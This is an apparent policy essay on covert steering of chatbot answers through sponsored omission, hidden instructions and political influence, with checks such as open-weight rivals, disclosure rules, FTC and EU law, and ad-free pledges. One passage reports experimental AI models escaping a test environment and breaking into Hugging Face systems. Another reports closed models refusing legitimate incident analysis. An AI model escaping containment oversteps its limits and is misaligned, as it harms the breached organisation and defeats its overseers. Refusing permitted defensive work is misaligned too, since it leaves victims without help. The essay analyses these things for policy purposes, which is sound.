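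### When a rival is missing from the answer

Nearly all of this research measures persuasion, in which a chatbot argues for something and the user accepts or rejects the argument. A chatbot can also steer by selection, choosing what the user gets to consider. Suppose three laptops would suit the student. A is the best, B is nearly as good, and C is worse. The maker of B pays the host to leave A out. The chatbot describes B and C fairly, and the student compares them carefully and buys B.

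The student judged the laptops on their merits, as the counter-argument says people do. Better judgement would only have made the student more certain that B was better than C. Mercier's safeguards would not have helped either, because there was no false or suspicious statement to reject. Evidence that people resist persuasion is therefore weak evidence that they resist selection.

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the experiments in *Science* and *Nature*, Argyle writes that people can follow the better argument only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. Selection violates this condition, which Mill's argument also depends on. He objected to silencing opinions because nobody can weigh an argument they never hear. If a company leaves a candidate's best argument out of its chatbot's answers, the candidate can still make it elsewhere,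 but for a voter who looks nowhere else, the effect is similar to silencing the candidate.

Fisher and colleagues found signs of selection. The biased and neutral models used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but raised different considerations. The conservative model emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model emphasized fairness and the needs of vulnerable residents. Because the models also recommended different budgets, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from this choice of emphasis. None of the political experiments removed an option or argument and measured the result, so nobody knows how large the effect of omission alone would be.

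Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot says. That is true of added arguments, but when a chatbot omits laptop A, no sentence in the answer reveals the omission. An auditor has to notice that A appears less often than it should. The maker of A has a good reason to look for this. Companies already pay marketing agencies to track how often chatbots mention their products, so A's maker may notice the omission long before users do.

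Competition among ideas also requires people to know who is speaking. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how much this matters. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and told all of them that it came from a campaign promoting that policy. The chatbot was identical for everyone, but some people saw a label and others a fuller disclosure:

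| What participants saw | Change in opinion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no real difference, since almost everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. When people learned the chatbot's aim and could read its instructions, its influence fell by half but did not disappear. The counter-argument is right that people discount a source when they know what it is trying to do, but a company that steers answers in secret withholds that knowledge.

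A general warning of bias helps less. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and ChatGPT tried to correct it. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning made the correction 28% less effective, and people who saw it argued more. ChatGPT's corrections matched the consensus among economists, so the warning left people further from expert opinion. Distrust protects people from a biased chatbot, but it also makes them less likely to accept a good answer from an unbiased one.

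### Asking again or asking another chatbot

A defender of the counter-argument can reply that omission influences only people who stop at one answer. A student can ask the chatbot what else is available, request a full comparison or ask a different chatbot. This is easier with a chatbot than with a newspaper, because a reader cannot ask a newspaper for the article it left out.

Asking the same chatbot again is the weakest of these remedies. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, participants sent between three and twenty messages. Many asked for the pros and cons of a topic, and some argued with the model. The biased models still influenced them, because the same hidden instructions shaped every reply.

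About 54% of participants who used a biased model recognised that it was biased, but they seemed to be influenced as much as those who did not. This comparison involved few people, and the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed the bias, so they could have missed a modest benefit from noticing it. Participants who said they knew more than most people about AI were somewhat less affected on some of the questions.

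The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democratic voter in Los Angeles who got a firmer recommendation from Claude after a follow-up question, in which she asked for links to respected progressive groups and help with voting strategically. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race and advised her to vote for the mayor, Karen Bass, rather than another candidate, Nithya Raman, to stop a Republican. She could check the advice against the guides, but Claude had chosen which ones to show her. Nothing suggests that anyone had steered Claude, but a steered chatbot could have left out a guide that favoured Raman.

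Asking for a comparison can work better, but the table request that Maier and colleagues tested succeeded with models that had been given every flight. If the host removes laptop A from the search results before they reach the model, asking for a table of laptops will not bring it back.

Asking another chatbot is the most promising remedy, because a second company may have no deal with the sponsor. No published experiment seems to have tested how often people do this or whether it corrects a biased answer. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that offer more than one voice, describes even the effects of varying a chatbot's persona as understudied. Anthropic's election safeguards update encourages people to verify anything important through official sources, but this advice doesn't show how many people do so.

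An invented example shows how many people would have to check. Suppose that 60% of students would buy laptop A, 30% B and 10% C if the answer included all three. The host then removes A, and the students who would have bought it split three to one between B and C, as the other students do.

| Share of A's buyers who find it elsewhere | Buy A | Buy B | Buy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 30% | 10% |
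| 80% | 48% | 39% | 13% |
| 40% | 24% | 57% | 19% |
| None | 0% | 75% | 25% |

Even if 80% of A's buyers find A elsewhere, B's sales rise by almost a third. A sponsor can therefore get good value even when most people use many sources. A second source also protects people less if it has the same gap, for instance because both chatbots retrieved the same planted pages.

### Do closed rivals already punish bias?

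The field experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some evidence that users would leave a biased chatbot. Participants exposed to hidden persuasion rated the chatbot as more biased than users of the unmodified version did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was small, about 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Neither their trust in the chatbot nor the number of messages they sent fell measurably. But the researchers paid all participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment could not show how many would have left without the money.

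These users were reacting to remarks that sometimes seemed out of place. If a chatbot omits one laptop from an answer about laptops, users have less to notice and so less reason to leave. As the economic models of competition suggested, rivals can punish only the bias that customers discover. Users can still get a second opinion from a closed competitor or switch to it, and for someone who wants only that, it may do as well as an open model.

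Open weights help more when every large company faces the same pressure, such as from a government that can threaten them all, or when a user wants a model that no host can change. They also help people who want to persuade others. Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies. This raised its effect on opinions from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A political group could do the same and offer the result as an independent alternative to the large companies' chatbots.

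## Whether open-weight models are competitive enough to be a real alternative

A user who suspects a chatbot company of steering its answers can punish it only by switching to an alternative. An open-weight model can be that alternative if it answers nearly as well, is affordable, works without an engineer's help and is free of the influence the user wants to escape. If it fails any of these conditions, few people will leave, and the break-even model described earlier implies that a company expecting few departures can profit from a sponsor even when exposure is likely.

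### How far behind open models are

Closed models are still ahead. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 points on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. This was the highest score of any publicly available model. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts such gaps into time by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 points 93 days earlier, so people using Kimi in early December had a model roughly as good as the best closed model of 1 September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

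The Progress Index uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It estimates each model's ability, θ, together with each question's difficulty, b. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. This puts old and new models on one scale even though the tests have changed. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which is better suited to comparing current models. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 as the most capable open-weight models, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. All four are Chinese.

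The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests in its Capabilities Index, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each can complete. The task length that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)). For open models, it doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but other evidence gives little sign of that. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings.

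The lag also depends on the skill:

| What the tests measure | Open models' lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General ability, average for early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |

These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to them. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, though this makes no difference to a user choosing among released ones.

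For the student choosing a laptop, the most relevant skill is web research. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, beat its closed competitors on BrowseComp, which tests this skill, though the developers themselves ran most of the tests in this comparison. Closed models did better at professional work. Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. That lead corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Moonshot concedes that K3's conversation is less polished. In a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. This difference would matter to a voter who wanted to load both candidates' complete budgets.

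A model three or four months behind can compare two laptops or explain a tax plan well. But people who use one assistant for everything will judge the alternative by their hardest tasks. A lawyer who needs Fable for contracts is unlikely to give it up over a suspicious shopping recommendation.

### Who uses them

Companies' use of open-weight models grew quickly in 2026, but estimates of their share vary widely. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures based its annual report on business use of AI, *2026* (2026), on a survey of about 400 decision-makers at American companies. Two other sets of figures come from gateways, services through which developers send requests to many companies' models. The first, from Databricks, covers traffic from more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026), and Blake (2026) gives the results in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled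 in Enterprises*. The second comes from Vercel, which hosts websites and apps. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, and heise online (2026) reported on it.

| Customers | Date in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies (Menlo Ventures) | September | 19% | 4% |
| Databricks (Blake) | July | 7.3% | – |
| Databricks (Blake) | November | 30.9% | – |
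| Vercel (Vaughan-Nichols) | August | 56% | 14% |
| Vercel (heise online) | October | over 70% | – |

Open models' high share of Vercel's traffic probably reflects its customers, since developers who want to switch easily between models have the most reason to use a gateway. A few heavy users can also account for much of the traffic. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that in June only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open model in production, although open models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens.

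Tokens are an even worse guide to how many people use a model. On OpenRouter, another gateway, 79% of tokens in November came from agents, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Agents are programs that may call a model dozens of times to finish one job, rereading their own work each time. There seem to be no good figures on how many members of the public use open-weight models, knowingly or not.

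Supporters of open models also point to how concentrated the market is. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) puts three providers' share of American companies' AI use through APIs at roughly 88%. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which develops open models, and the figure comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. The 88% is also a year old, and combines 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Menlo's new report puts their shares of companies' API spending at 55%, 31% and 9%, or 95% together.

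These are shares of spending, however, and open models are cheap. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports Menlo's average prices as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. If open models handle 19% of the tokens, their share of spending should be

(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%,

which matches Menlo's figure. So the three companies do dominate, but by less than 95% suggests. And because the survey covers businesses that buy access to models, it does not measure what matters most for steering, which is how many people ask each company's chatbot for advice.

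The gateway figures show that developers can now switch providers quickly. The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) reported that only 11% of teams had changed provider in the year to mid-2025. But according to Vercel, DeepSeek rose from under 1% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in April 2026 to second place, behind Anthropic, in July. Among personal assistants, Google's share fell by more than half in one month while DeepSeek's more than tripled.

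A host that steered its model's answers could therefore lose business customers within weeks, if those customers noticed and cared. The people using those personal assistants probably had no say in the switch, and many may not have known about it. The developers may also have switched mainly to save money.

Even companies that adopt open models rarely run them alone. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports Menlo's finding that 10% of AI developers train open models further, and that 91% of those rely on outside partners to do it. The coding tool Cursor, for example, built on a Chinese open model and used a specialist host, Fireworks, to run it during training. A programmer using Cursor depends on at least three companies, any of which could influence the tool's output.

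### What it costs to run one

The leading open models are far too large to run on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A good laptop has 32 gigabytes of memory, less than a fortieth of that.

Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B needed graphics processors costing at least $200,000. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters, K3 would need roughly $1.4 million worth.

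Renting processors avoids the cost of buying them. Just holding K3's compressed weights would take 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size. Three servers with eight of these processors each would leave some memory for conversations. At an assumed $3 an hour per processor, the servers would cost $72 an hour, or about $52,000 a month.

Paying a host by the token is much cheaper, because thousands of customers share the same hardware. If the student asks 20 questions a day, and each question and its answer together take 2,000 tokens, the total is 1.2 million tokens a month.

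| Way of using an open model | Rough cost to one person |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on the person's own hardware | $1.4 million, plus electricity |
| Kimi K3 on rented hardware | $72 an hour |
| An average open model through a host's API | 16 cents a month |
| A small model on a computer the person already owns | Electricity |

A leading model costs more than the average, but even at ten times the average price, the student would pay a host less than $2 a month. But prices can rise. According to Mozilla, the first increase in an open model's list price came on 16 August, when DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

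A group could also rent the hardware together. If a doctors' association with 10,000 members rented the three servers, each member would pay about $5 a month. If each member used the model as much as the student, the servers would have to process about 4,600 tokens a second on average, and more at busy times, so the association might need more servers. The association would control the system prompt, and its members would need to trust only the association, the cloud company and whoever trained the model.

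Paying a host to run an open model is cheap, but it again gives a company the chance to interfere with the answers. The tests of commercial Llama services showed that hosts do not always run exactly the model that the developer published. However, several hosts usually offer the same open model, so customers can compare them, which is impossible with a closed model that only its developer runs. If the student sends one question many times to the same model at two hosts, with no system prompt, and only one host's answers favour the expensive laptop, something in that host's service has changed them.

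People who want to run a model themselves, without a host, have to accept a weaker one. Mozilla found that the best open model was 3 points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index in September, at 60% of its price. The best open model that fitted on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fitted on a single graphics processor was 23 points behind. Still, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics processor matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Someone with a powerful gaming computer could therefore have a private assistant about as good as the one most people were happy to use last year.

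Open models can be difficult to set up. In Mozilla's survey with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But the share of projects that reached production was 12 percentage points lower with open models. When 1,411 developers named their difficulties, 27% mentioned the cost of computing, 24% maintenance and 23% the complexity of deployment. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. If professionals struggle with setup, few students or voters will set up a model themselves.

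### Does openness free users or developers?

Open-source software has already faced this problem. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that the open-source movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. In the first decades of computing, most customers were laboratories and other organisations that wrote many of their own programs. Manufacturers often supplied the source code, which customers changed to suit themselves. Universities could license the operating system UNIX from Bell Labs for as little as $150, and their programmers modified it freely.

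Cursor's engineers can choose among a dozen models and retrain the one they like, but a student using a free app has to accept whatever its host chose. Open-source software has a similar limit. An Android phone runs on Linux, whose code anyone may change, but most computer users cannot program, and the phone's owner still has little control over the apps or the advertising. Kelkar warns that supporters of open-weight models, like supporters of open-source software, share a method without agreeing on whom they want to free.

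One reply is that people can benefit from open weights without running a model themselves, just as readers benefit from other people's freedom to start newspapers. Open weights spare a newcomer the expense of training a model, so a consumer association, a library or a small company with paying subscribers could offer an honest chatbot to people who have never heard of weights. Such a provider would also have a reason to publish its system prompt, since it would rely mainly on trust to attract users.

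This reply is right about what open weights make possible, but it depends on hosts competing on honesty. So far, they compete most clearly on price, which customers can see. A free app built on an open model still has to earn money, and sponsors are an obvious source. The model itself would do little to keep sponsors from influencing its answers, since the open models in the flight experiments followed a sponsor's instructions about as readily as closed ones did.

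### Who makes them, and who pays

Switching from a closed chatbot to an open model helps only if the same party has not influenced both. Most of the best open models come from China. According to 岳, Chinese models receive 89% of what American companies spend on open models, with Kimi at 61%, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. Meta's Llama receives 7%. A timeline in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), includes ten key open-weight releases from January 2025 to August 2026. Nine are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

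How useful a Chinese open model is as a check depends on the question. A laptop maker that has paid an American chatbot company has not necessarily paid Moonshot, and China's content rules do not cover a tax cut in Ohio, so the student and the voter can probably get a fairly independent second opinion from one. These models are a poor alternative for someone asking about Taiwan, because the censorship is in their weights. And if one developer keeps 61% of the market, a sponsor or government that influenced its training could affect the answers from every host that uses its weights.

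Open models may also be less independent of closed ones than they look. American officials accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. If a closed model's answers favoured a brand, an open model trained on them might learn the same preference. This is not certain, since censorship has survived distillation in some experiments and disappeared in others.

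American companies have begun to release strong open models again. Meta led early on, and SemiAnalysis describes its Llama 2 70B, from 2023, as the first open model to approach the best closed ones. In August 2026, Axios described the two Muse models that Meta was opening as the largest American open models. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was still about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Americans who refuse to use Chinese models roughly double their lag behind the closed leader.

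Chinese companies do not make all their models open-weight. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but Epoch AI's data lists Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (March 2026) as available only through an API. A developer can build a reputation with free models and then keep its best one closed, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have no obligation to continue publishing theirs.

Developers have some financial reason to stop releasing open-weight models. 观察者网 reports Menlo's estimate that use of open models has reached about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. At $0.13 per million tokens, that is worth about $4.5 billion a year, divided among all the developers and hosts. Closed models, with 81% of the tokens at $0.70 per million, would bring in roughly $100 billion a year. A developer may also earn nothing when another company hosts its model, unless the licence requires payment.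 Epoch AI classes some models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, as open-weight with restricted use.

Income from other businesses therefore pays for much of the work on open-weight models. Amazon earns money by renting out computers that run these models, and Meta earns it from advertising. Moonshot and DeepSeek sell access to their own models but compete with hosts that had no training costs. If the accusations of distillation are true, American developers of closed models have also borne part of the cost without agreeing to it.

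Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) concludes that the future of open models is "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". It predicts that companies will adopt them for repetitive, automated work, and that this success will attract investment in efficient models for particular fields. Such models could succeed commercially without being much use as general assistants that compete with ChatGPT.

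If new open-weight models stopped coming out, people could keep using the ones they had already downloaded, and hosts could keep offering them. But these models would fall further behind newer ones every month, and without web search their answers would leave out laptops released after their training.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

Governments could also cut off the supply of open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the two rivals both warned American policymakers in 2026 about powerful open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that such models are harder to keep safe because once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse.

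OpenAI's position is more mixed. Unlike Anthropic, it signed the industry letter in favour of open weights, and it has released an open model. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI sees open source as part of "democratizing access" but wants it to develop within a national framework, which the company has not described in detail. OpenAI has warned against distillation but has also said that progress in Chinese open models is not an argument against openness.

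US officials have taken different positions on Chinese models. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency considers Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the administration was still working out those standards. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it.

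Sacks's warning has some merit, since Anthropic and OpenAI would gain customers if their free competitors disappeared. But the letter's signatories include companies that would gain from the opposite policy, so the argument about misuse has to be judged on its evidence rather than on who benefits.

The technique Perplexity used to train the censorship out of DeepSeek's model can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is similar. Once a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, defenders have about that long to prepare before anyone can download a model that can do the same.

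In October, Epoch AI showed that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes for the Firefox browser to develop attacks. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked out from such code what flaws the fixes repaired, and produced working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim. If a criminal used a closed model this way, its developer could close the account, but Z.ai cannot take GLM-5.3 back from people who have downloaded it.

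Kostanyan replies that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. An open model adds little if it only gives criminals what they can already get from other models or a search engine. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it is less reassuring as open models improve. The first open model to reach a new level of hacking ability adds the most risk, and each later one can be defended on the grounds that earlier models already had that ability.

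His other reply is that defenders need open models too. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to analyse the records because their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. The case shows that closed models can also cause harm and that their safeguards can hinder the victims of an attack. Developers of closed models could partly solve this by giving verified defenders fuller access, though defenders would then depend on the developers' permission.

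Supporters of open weights as a check on steering want open models to be nearly as good as closed ones, but the closer the two become, the more a criminal gains from each release. The conflict is only partial, because a model can compare laptops or explain tax plans without being able to attack a browser. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous skills might leave plenty of models that give good advice. It would be harder to write than a general ban, since the same training in programming and reasoning improves both advice and attacks.

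A ban on Chinese models would do much more damage to the check. It could force American hosts to drop the models that now receive 89% of companies' spending on open weights, though it could not delete the copies on people's computers. Their users would be left with Ergo, Meta's models and a few others, most of them from companies that also sell advertising or closed AI services. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because people can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones.

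## Labels, law and ad-free services as other checks

If governments banned the best open-weight models, or the remaining ones fell too far behind, most people would have only a few closed services to choose from. Laws, company promises and outside audits could still protect them, either by making steering more likely to come to light or by making it more expensive once it does. The break-even model from earlier needs one more term for the expense. Let f be the average penalty per user, such as fines and damages, that a company pays after exposure. Steering then pays when

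b > d × (m × v + f).

Suppose again that the sponsor pays $6 per user, the chance of exposure is one in ten, and half of the users, worth $40 each, leave if it happens. Honesty is more profitable only if the penalty exceeds $40 per user. If the chance of exposure is one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $580 per user.

### American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which are those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their decisions. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*, from 2015, explains how the commission applies this to disguised advertising. In 1968, the FTC objected to a newspaper column that advertised local restaurants in the style of a news feature. In 1989, it challenged "Consumer Challenge", a television programme that was presented as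 an investigation of a brand of sunglasses but was an advertisement for them.

The commission treats search engines the same way. It reasons that people expect search results to be ranked by relevance, so a company that hides payments for higher rankings deceives them. The FTC considers a misleading format deceptive even if the claims about the product are accurate. In May 2023, FTC staff extended the principle to AI, writing that people should know if a commercial relationship is steering a response towards a product.

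An undisclosed sponsored sentence about a laptop is therefore very probably already illegal in the United States. The law is less clear about a chatbot that recommends treadmills in general or omits a competitor, since neither answer contains an advertisement to label. The penalties are also weak, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act under section 5 alone. It usually obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

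A newer rule on reviews, which took effect on 21 October 2024, allows fines for a first knowing violation, as Di Giacomo explains in *FTC Rules on Native Ads, Endorsements and Reviews for Sellers*. Among other things, it bars a business from falsely presenting a website or organisation it controls as a source of independent opinions on products that include its own. That might cover a chatbot that secretly favours its owner's laptops, though nobody seems to have tested this in court.

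In July 2026, the FTC proposed applying section 5 to steering of every kind. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that AI companies market their products as accurate, so a company deceives its customers if it secretly makes its system serve another aim. Unintentional errors by the model would not count as deception. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the motives the FTC lists include profit and a wish to shape public opinion. Inside Privacy (2026) adds that the FTC's examples include changing answers in response to political pressure.

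A company could avoid liability by telling users about its other aim. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), another law firm, explains that a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and that the more the aim would surprise users, the more prominent the disclosure would have to be. But the firm adds that the statement would be guidance, not a rule, and would create no new duties. Comments closed on 31 July, and the commission does not seem to have adopted a final version.

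Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the commission to withdraw the proposal. They argued that every model reflects its developer's choices, so there is no unaltered version for a company to return to. They compared the proposal to ordering newspapers to either change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer about their ideology, which American courts would not allow. A later commission could use the same power against answers about vaccines or the climate. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, stressed that the FTC's authority covers only acts "in or affecting commerce".

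These objections are strong when the influence is political. An owner who tells a chatbot to favour one candidate's tax plan resembles a publisher who endorses a candidate, and the First Amendment probably protects both. The commission's motives are also open to question, because when the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, its chairman said the final policy would advance President Trump's goals for AI. The objections are weaker when the influence comes from secret payments. The three groups accept that the FTC may punish false claims about what a product does, and the commission has already acted against companies that exaggerated what an AI "lawyer" and a program for detecting AI-written text could do.

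Congress could settle some of the doubts about paid influence. The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (Magaziner, 2026), a House bill with text dated 11 August, would require chatbots with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose paid mentions, rankings and omissions. It would also cover system prompts, retrieved sources and fine-tuning data that a third party supplied or funded as part of a deal. If a laptop maker paid a host to leave out a better rival, the host would have to disclose the deal alongside the answer.

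The bill would make steering easier to discover as well as more expensive. Hosts would have to keep an up-to-date internal register of every such deal and let users ask whether one had affected an answer. The register would not be public, but an employee could leak it and a court could demand it. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for up to $1,000, or for their actual loss if that was greater, and a court could triple the $1,000 for deliberate violations. In the example above, 4% of the steered users would have to win $1,000 each to reach the $40 threshold, or 58% if the chance of exposure were one in a hundred.

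The bill defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of money, data, preferential access or something else of value. A candidate who paid for favourable answers might fall within that definition, but an owner acting on personal conviction would not. A company promoting its own products would also fall outside it, because the disclosure rules concern deals with third parties. The 50,000-user threshold would exempt many small apps, including some built on open-weight models.

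### European law

The European Union's AI Act has the most severe penalties but would probably help the student least. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

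A student who pays $200 too much for a decent laptop has probably not suffered significant harm, but a borrower whom a chatbot steers to a payday lender could more plausibly claim it. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exempts common and legitimate practices such as advertising, but only if they comply with other laws. A hidden advertisement would have trouble meeting that condition.

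An older consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, fits the student's case better. Under Article 7, a trader misleads consumers by failing to make a commercial purpose clear when that omission is likely to affect what they buy. An amendment in force since May 2022 also bans undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. It is debatable whether a paragraph of generated text counts as a search result, but Article 7 does not depend on that.

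The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on the largest online services. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* reports that the Commission cited ChatGPT's ability to answer questions, including by searching the web. OpenAI has about four months to comply. PPC Land (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) in January 2027.

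OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to elections and consumer protection (Articles 34 and 35), pay for a yearly independent audit (Article 37) and publish a searchable collection of its advertisements (Article 39). Researchers could use the collection to help compare how often ChatGPT recommends advertisers with how often it recommends similar companies that don't advertise. A secret sponsor would appear in the collection only if OpenAI chose to list the deal.

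Article 26 of the DSA requires online platforms to label each advertisement. ChatGPT has been designated as a search engine, which the DSA treats as a separate category, and the DSA's definition of an advertisement refers only to platforms. A sponsored sentence in ChatGPT might therefore escape the DSA's labelling duty, though not the consumer directive. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, so smaller chatbots have none of the duties that come with it.

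The DSA caps fines at 6% of yearly worldwide turnover. For a company with yearly revenue of $100 per user, the maximum fine is $6 per user, well below the $40 needed in the example.

For the voter, the relevant law is Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025. It requires a label naming the sponsor and a notice with details such as the amount paid. Article 3 defines political advertising as a message published "by any means" on behalf of a political actor, or one designed and likely to influence a vote. If a candidate paid for a favourable sentence about a tax plan, the regulation would probably apply, even if each user saw different wording.

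The regulation less clearly covers an owner who acts without payment. The definition includes messages prepared through "in-house activities", which might cover a company instructing its own chatbot to favour a candidate. But the regulation also protects editorial content and personal opinions, and the owner would claim that protection. No regulator or court seems to have decided such a case yet.

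### Promises and paid plans

A company can also give up advertising voluntarily. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, from February 2026, promises no sponsored links beside users' conversations, no advertiser influence on Claude's responses, and no product placements in them that users did not ask for. Anthropic gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would consider causes such as stress or habits, while one with advertising would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the responses would reward the company for keeping people in the chat longer than they need.

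Anthropic's promise has some legal force. If the company secretly sold recommendations, the FTC could treat the promise as a false claim about a product, the kind of case it has brought for decades. Anthropic would also lose customers who chose Claude because of the promise. These consequences make exposure more damaging but not more likely. Anthropic's business model may make exposure a little more likely, since a company with no advertising department would have to involve new people in a secret deal, and any of them might reveal it.

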